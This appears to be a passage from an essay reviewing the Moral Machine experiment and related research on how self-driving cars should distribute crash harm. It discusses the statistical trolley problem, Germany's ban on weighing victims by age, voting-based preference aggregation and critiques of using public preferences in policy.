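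The Moral Machine deliberately left out the option of slowing down and stopping safely. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that nearly everyone would have chosen it, which would have revealed nothing about their priorities. They also give a standard experimental reason for keeping the scenarios simple, which is that a realistic crash has so many features that the answers would apply only to that crash.

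Their stronger answer is what they call the statistical trolley problem. When a self-driving car passes between a truck and a cyclist, its program sets how much room it leaves on each side. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passenger slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. The difference is negligible on one journey, but over millions of journeys it determines who dies. In their example, conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. Two self-driving programs would each reduce the total from 100 deaths to 20. Program A kills 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and program B kills 1 passenger and 19 cyclists.

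Program A cuts passenger deaths by 81% and cyclist deaths by 75%, while program B cuts them by 99% and 5%. A rule that minimises total deaths does not favour either program. Under program B, cyclists get almost none of the benefit, although nobody told a car to sacrifice one. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, compare such software with the bull bar. Regulators could see from the bull bar's effects that it moved harm from one group to another, and they banned it without needing to find a driver who had chosen to kill a pedestrian. The same trade-off in software is harder to notice, and Bonnefon and colleagues argue that a simple dilemma puts it in a form the public can understand and discuss.

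This answer shows that cars distribute harm even if they never face a trolley problem, but not that people's views about deaths that are certain carry over to small risks. Awad and colleagues concede that their data are only a starting point for studying the statistical version. There is evidence that the views change. In experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people became more willing to save pedestrians as the stated risk to them rose. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debate, reports a finding that people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that produced the best outcome.

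In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) studied small risks directly. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 Germans a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and let them move it left or right. Participants knew that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. A collision was least likely in the middle position, but participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash so that fewer people would die if one happened. The preference for saving more lives therefore also holds in ordinary traffic, at least in Germany.

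Krügel and Uhl also criticise the statistical trolley problem for counting deaths over many journeys, which hides the trade-off between how likely a crash is and how bad it would be. They point out that even someone who wants to minimise deaths may not have a ready answer when choosing between a one-in-two risk of killing one person and a one-in-three risk of killing two. The second option has the higher expected number of deaths (0.67 against 0.5), but expected deaths are only one way to compare risks.

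Participants positioned the car in much the same way when they imagined themselves inside it. Krügel and Uhl think this may soften the social dilemma that Shariff and his co-authors described in 2016. They ruled out the possibility that people simply didn't know which position was safest for the car with a follow-up, in which 92% of 108 participants correctly chose the middle. But they had asked where the car should drive, and the 2016 participants also approved of sacrificing themselves when asked what was moral. The selfish preference appeared when those participants were asked what they would buy, a question Krügel and Uhl did not ask.

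The same distinction limits another defence of these surveys. Critics say that hypothetical answers poorly predict what people would do in a real emergency. Awad and colleagues reply that a driver's panicked reaction is irrelevant, since a car can be programmed to do what people think best when they have time to reflect. This works for a survey about morality. But researchers who want to predict whether people will refuse a car need to know what people would really do, and calm reflection may be a poor guide to that.

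### Whether the dilemmas frighten people

Surveys about deadly crashes could also damage the public trust they are supposed to protect. The 2020 experiment by Bonnefon and colleagues is some evidence against this, because reading crash dilemmas made no detectable difference to people's attitudes. But the experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. They recruited 400 Americans online, and 369 finished the survey. The main comparison excluded everyone who had already heard of such dilemmas, leaving 132 people who read the dilemmas before answering and 132 who answered first.

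The researchers calculated how strongly the data favoured no effect over some effect. The ratio was 7.4 to 1 for expected safety, 6.7 to 1 for choosing a self-driving car and 5.8 to 1 for fear. These ratios reasonably support the conclusion that reading the dilemmas did no harm. For excitement, the ratio was only 2.2 to 1. People who had read the dilemmas first rated their excitement at about 3.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the others, and the data are compatible with a true drop of almost a whole point.

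The experiment measured attitudes immediately after people read three short, fictional cases. It gives researchers some reassurance about running surveys but cannot predict how the public would react to weeks of news about a real car that had killed a child to save its passenger. Awad and colleagues thought moral preferences might change once such crashes had identifiable victims, and offered the Moral Machine's results as a baseline for measuring that change.

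## What public preferences should count for

Even with a perfect survey, a government would still have to decide what to do with the results. It could accommodate the public's preference, try to change it, or override it and deal with the anger. In 2015 Shariff and his co-authors said only that surveys should inform the rules and not dictate them, which is compatible with all three options. Their later advice was more specific but varied.

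### From persuasion to tie-breaking

The 2017 essay led by Shariff is mostly about persuasion. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan thought regulators were unlikely to allow cars that protected their passengers at any cost to others, so somebody would have to calm buyers' fear that their own car might harm them. They suggested talking about absolute risk. In an invented example, a driver's yearly risk of dying in a crash is 100 in a million in an ordinary car, 20 in a self-protective self-driving car and 22 in a utilitarian one. A buyer comparing the two self-driving cars would see that the utilitarian one is 10% more dangerous, but switching from an ordinary car to either of them would cut the risk by about 80%.

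They also suggested appealing to buyers' wish to look good. The Toyota Prius's distinctive shape lets its owners display their concern for the environment, and owning a self-driving car could likewise signal that someone is safe and public-spirited. Legislators, they wrote, should not give in to fears of low-probability risks and should teach people about the real ones. If legislators felt they had to act, they could offer "fear placebos", conspicuous, inexpensive gestures that reassure people without reducing the benefits of the cars.

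Telling buyers their absolute risk corrects a mistake, whereas a fear placebo soothes them without correcting it. The advice to resist fears of improbable events is compatible with a research programme about improbable crashes, because people can misjudge how often something happens without being wrong about what should happen when it does. But Shariff and his co-authors do not draw that distinction in the essay, and their argument about adoption gives regulators reason to worry about both kinds of judgement, since groundless fears also keep buyers away.

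In the 2018 Moral Machine paper, Awad and colleagues gave the public a larger role. They wrote that engineers and ethicists could not decide alone, but that policymakers need not follow public opinion or treat it as "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Yet they ended by hoping that communities would decide what is right and make sure that "machines, unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences". A reader could fairly take that as a proposal to program the preferences into self-driving cars.

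In their 2020 chapter on the ethical opt-out, Bonnefon and colleagues called themselves "agnostic" about whether governments should educate the public or accommodate it. If ethicists ever agreed on the right principles, governments might try to win people over by argument or subtle nudges instead of adjusting the principles. The chapter's case for running surveys holds either way, so it does not help a government choose between the two.

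*Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, published the same year, sets out a division of labour. Engineers report what the cars can do, and philosophers, lawyers and social theorists propose how they ought to behave. Behavioural scientists measure what the public expects. Regulators monitor the cars on the road, publish the data and change manufacturers' incentives. Awad and colleagues agreed with their critics that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. Experts who go against the public should expect friction and prepare a justification. If experts cannot agree, they may use the public's preferences as a tie-breaker.

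Using public preferences as a tie-breaker gives the public much more power than using them as a warning of friction. Experts who receive a warning still make the decision, but a tie-breaker lets the public decide the questions that experts find hardest. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, a Behavioral Scientist essay by members of the Moral Machine team, gives an example. A German government commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. It is hard to see how a programmer could follow both rules when a car must hit either five people or one. The team suggested that policymakers could look to citizens' preferences in such a case.

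### Germany's rule against considering age

The same commission published its rules in 2017, before the Moral Machine results appeared. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the website's visitors did. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which visitors strongly favoured. But it also prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, whereas visitors strongly preferred to spare the young. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, explains that a 2021 German Act similarly bars a car's accident-avoidance system from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

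Awad and colleagues warned that a government which gives children no special status would have to explain its reasons and handle the strong backlash that they thought would "inevitably occur" when a car sacrificed children. Their results suggest what objections a regulator who keeps Rule 9 would face. The four characters that visitors spared most were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, so the regulator should prepare to talk about children. The gap of 49 percentage points, however, was between young and old characters. A girl on her own was only 15 points more likely to be spared than an adult on their own, so the larger figure would be a poor argument for putting children ahead of adults in general.

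A regulator cannot learn from these answers how many people would protest or stop using the cars. Visitors did not read the commission's reasons before choosing, so their answers do not show whether a good explanation would satisfy them. The answers also do not show how the public would react to a rule that favored the young, if a family learned that software had killed their grandmother because she was old. Since most people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it, "inevitably" is too strong. Disagreement with the commission, however widespread, does not prove it wrong.

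Predictions about other countries have a similar weakness. Awad and colleagues suggested that a rule favouring pedestrians who cross legally over jaywalkers might be accepted in the Netherlands and Singapore but cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Yet people in all five countries preferred to spare those crossing legally, differing only in how strongly, and people who mildly favour a rule do not usually get angry about it.

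For now, Rule 9 forbids something that manufacturers could not do reliably anyway. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, writes that current systems cannot reliably recognise age, sex or social status, or even always count the people in front of them. These systems can still treat people unequally by accident. Sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, so a car that gives age no weight may still be more dangerous to children. Developers can reduce the problem by labelling groups separately in the training data and testing how well the car detects each one. Governments could therefore help protect children without giving up Rule 9.

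### A car that predicts the vote

Some of the Moral Machine's creators were willing to have machines decide by public preference. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, designed software that would choose between outcomes by predicting how the public would vote. Rahwan, Awad and Dsouza were co-authors, but Shariff and Bonnefon were not. The team reasoned that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles, so programmers have no correct ones to copy but can estimate what society thinks.

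The researchers used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors. They described each outcome by features such as the number, age and sex of the victims, and used each visitor's choices to estimate the weight that visitor gave each feature. An outcome's score for a visitor, μ, is the sum of its weighted features. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds random variation to the scores. The probability that a visitor prefers outcome *a* to outcome *b* is then Φ(μₐ − μ_b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 84%.

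The software then averages everyone's weights into a single model of society, and the car picks the outcome with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in this model, that outcome would be a winner under many common voting rules, so nobody has to choose between them. The car would use the model only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not dictate an answer.

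However, averaging weights can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose three voters each give an outcome one point per life saved. Two of them do not care about age, and the third adds six points for saving a child. If a car can save either one child or two adults, two voters prefer the adults by 2 points to 1, and the third prefers the child by 7 to 2. The average bonus for a child is two points, so the child scores 3 and the adults score 2 in the combined model, even though two of the three voters prefer saving the adults. The proof does not rule this out, because it applies to the combined model and not to the original voters.

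Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that combining many people's moral views could produce better decisions than any one person's, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This applies to mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most people share would remain. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested other voting rules on the Moral Machine data, with a model of each country as a voter. The paper warned that its results did not show that such models were fit to use in applications or to automate moral reasoning. Rahwan, Awad and Dsouza had become more cautious by 2020, when they wrote with Shariff and Bonnefon that the website's answers were not enough on their own to inform the programming of cars.

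### Rejecting the experiment

The philosopher John Harris thinks the data should have no role. His paper *The Immoral Machine* (2019) attributes a four-step argument to the Moral Machine team. In his account, the team finds out what the public prefers, uses this to claim popular acceptance and reassure buyers and manufacturers, presumes that the public's agreement gives it a moral licence, and concludes that cars may be programmed to kill people outside to save those inside. Harris argues that the experiment fails on all four counts. A letter to *Nature* by Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) is titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*.

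The last two steps do not fairly describe what Shariff and his co-authors wrote. They said that policymakers could disregard the preferences, and their visitors slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. The third step is closer to the voting system. But Harris's objection also applies to the tie-breaker. If a majority's preference cannot make it permissible to kill one person instead of another, the experts' failure to agree does not change that. A defender of the tie-breaker would have to say that when experts reasonably disagree, both options are permissible and the public only chooses between them.

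### Screening preferences before using them

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue against relying only on public preferences or only on ethicists. They think many people would probably want cars to spare members of their own ethnic group, and that governments should ignore this preference however strong it is. Ethicists also disagree with each other. In the original trolley case, utilitarians require the driver to turn towards the one person, some of their opponents forbid it, and a strict egalitarian would toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance. Moral theories also rest partly on philosophers' own intuitions, which change with the wording of a case just as other people's do. Relying on philosophers alone would risk what Savulescu and colleagues call "the tyranny of the unusual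 few".

Their alternative adapts a method of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed adjusting moral judgments and principles until they fit together. Researchers first discard answers that depend on wording or passing moods, or that come from an unrepresentative group. Where possible, they also check people's stated preferences against their behavior. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed said they would end a pregnancy after a Down syndrome diagnosis, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Policymakers then compare the remaining preferences with the leading moral theories, drawing on citizens' juries where they can. The more theories support a preference, the stronger the case for letting it shape policy, and policymakers drop any preference that no reasonable theory supports.

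Savulescu and colleagues test the preferences found in the Moral Machine results against three ethical theories. Utilitarians want to produce the most well-being. Contractualists ask what people would choose if they did not know which person in the crash they would be. Kantians forbid sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others. None of the three supports favouring women over men, so Savulescu and colleagues discard that preference. The preference for saving more lives still has a strong claim to count, because utilitarians and contractualists both support it.

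The theories disagree about age. Utilitarians favour the young, who have more life ahead of them, and contractualists probably would too if the difference in age were large. The Kantian approach, as the German commission applied it, rules out considering age. Savulescu and colleagues tentatively suggest saving a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, which Rule 9 would forbid, but tossing a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old. They admit that they have no ready method for cases like this, where some theories support a widespread intuition and others reject it.

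Shariff and his coauthors were also too lenient in their screening. They judged the Moral Machine data fairly robust partly because visitors who relied on the pictures answered much like those who read the descriptions. But both groups chose between the same two options, so comparing them could not show how leaving out the option of equal treatment affected the answers.

Hölzer reports that Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair use the same method in a 2025 book and add human rights as a tie-breaker. They too find it morally unclear whether age should count, but conclude that it should be ignored because of the right to equality. Regulators using much the same method could therefore reach different rules, depending on how they break ties. Hölzer doubts that human rights add a separate reason here, since the ban on discrimination may just repeat a moral argument already found in the theories.

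### Evidence, legitimacy and resistance

These disagreements depend on what public preferences are supposed to contribute. They could be evidence about what is right. They could make a rule legitimate, if the people who bear its risks are entitled to a say in it. Or they could just help predict who will resist it.

The same answer can count differently for each purpose. Suppose someone wants cars to sacrifice homeless people first, out of contempt for them. A researcher looking for evidence about right and wrong should discard the answer. A company forecasting sales has to keep it, because prejudiced customers can also refuse to buy its cars. A government seeking legitimacy has to make sure that homeless people also have a fair part in the decision, which a website that relies on volunteers cannot guarantee.

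The opt-out argument supports using preferences only as a forecast. Shariff and his co-authors mostly rely on this argument, but they also write about giving people a voice and about communities deciding what is right, which are closer to arguments from legitimacy. The tie-breaker could serve any of the three purposes, and they do not say which. Saying that preferences should "inform" decisions is therefore precise enough to imply that a government should commission a survey, but it does not help a regulator who has read the survey decide whether to keep Rule 9, because the survey would have informed either decision.

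In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) come closer to a rule for overriding the public, and credit the approach to Savulescu and colleagues. If experts agree and the public is divided, the government should probably follow the experts and explain why. If the public is united against the experts' consensus, the case is harder, but the public's view may rest on bias, which psychologists can investigate. If experts reasonably disagree and the public does not, the government may follow the public once researchers have shown that the public consensus holds across different methods and groups and is free of prejudice. The review gives no advice for cases where experts and the public are both divided.

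The authors still use the opt-out argument, but they no longer rely on forecasting alone, because a forecast gives no grounds for excluding prejudice. They now let a public preference settle some questions, but only if it passes a test.

This works fairly well for the number of lives. The German commission left that question open and the public strongly favours saving more people, so the government could follow the public. For age, it depends on who counts as an expert. If only the commission counts, the experts agreed on a ban, and the hard case would be a public united against that ban. If Savulescu and colleagues also count, the experts are divided and a public consensus could decide the matter. But people's answers change so much when equal treatment is an option that there may be no consensus.

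The choice between passengers and other road users is even harder. The commission could not agree on it, and the public approves of one kind of car but prefers to buy another. Bonnefon and colleagues add that experts in the car industry favour passengers more than the general population does, and that companies avoid the subject because any position could alienate somebody. Bonnefon and colleagues regard how to weigh groups that disagree as a normative question, outside moral psychology.

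The test for bias also raises a normative question. Psychologists can show that an answer changes with the wording or goes along with hostility towards a group. But the experts already disagree about whether favouring a child over a pensioner is a prejudice or a defensible moral view, and no experiment can show which it is.
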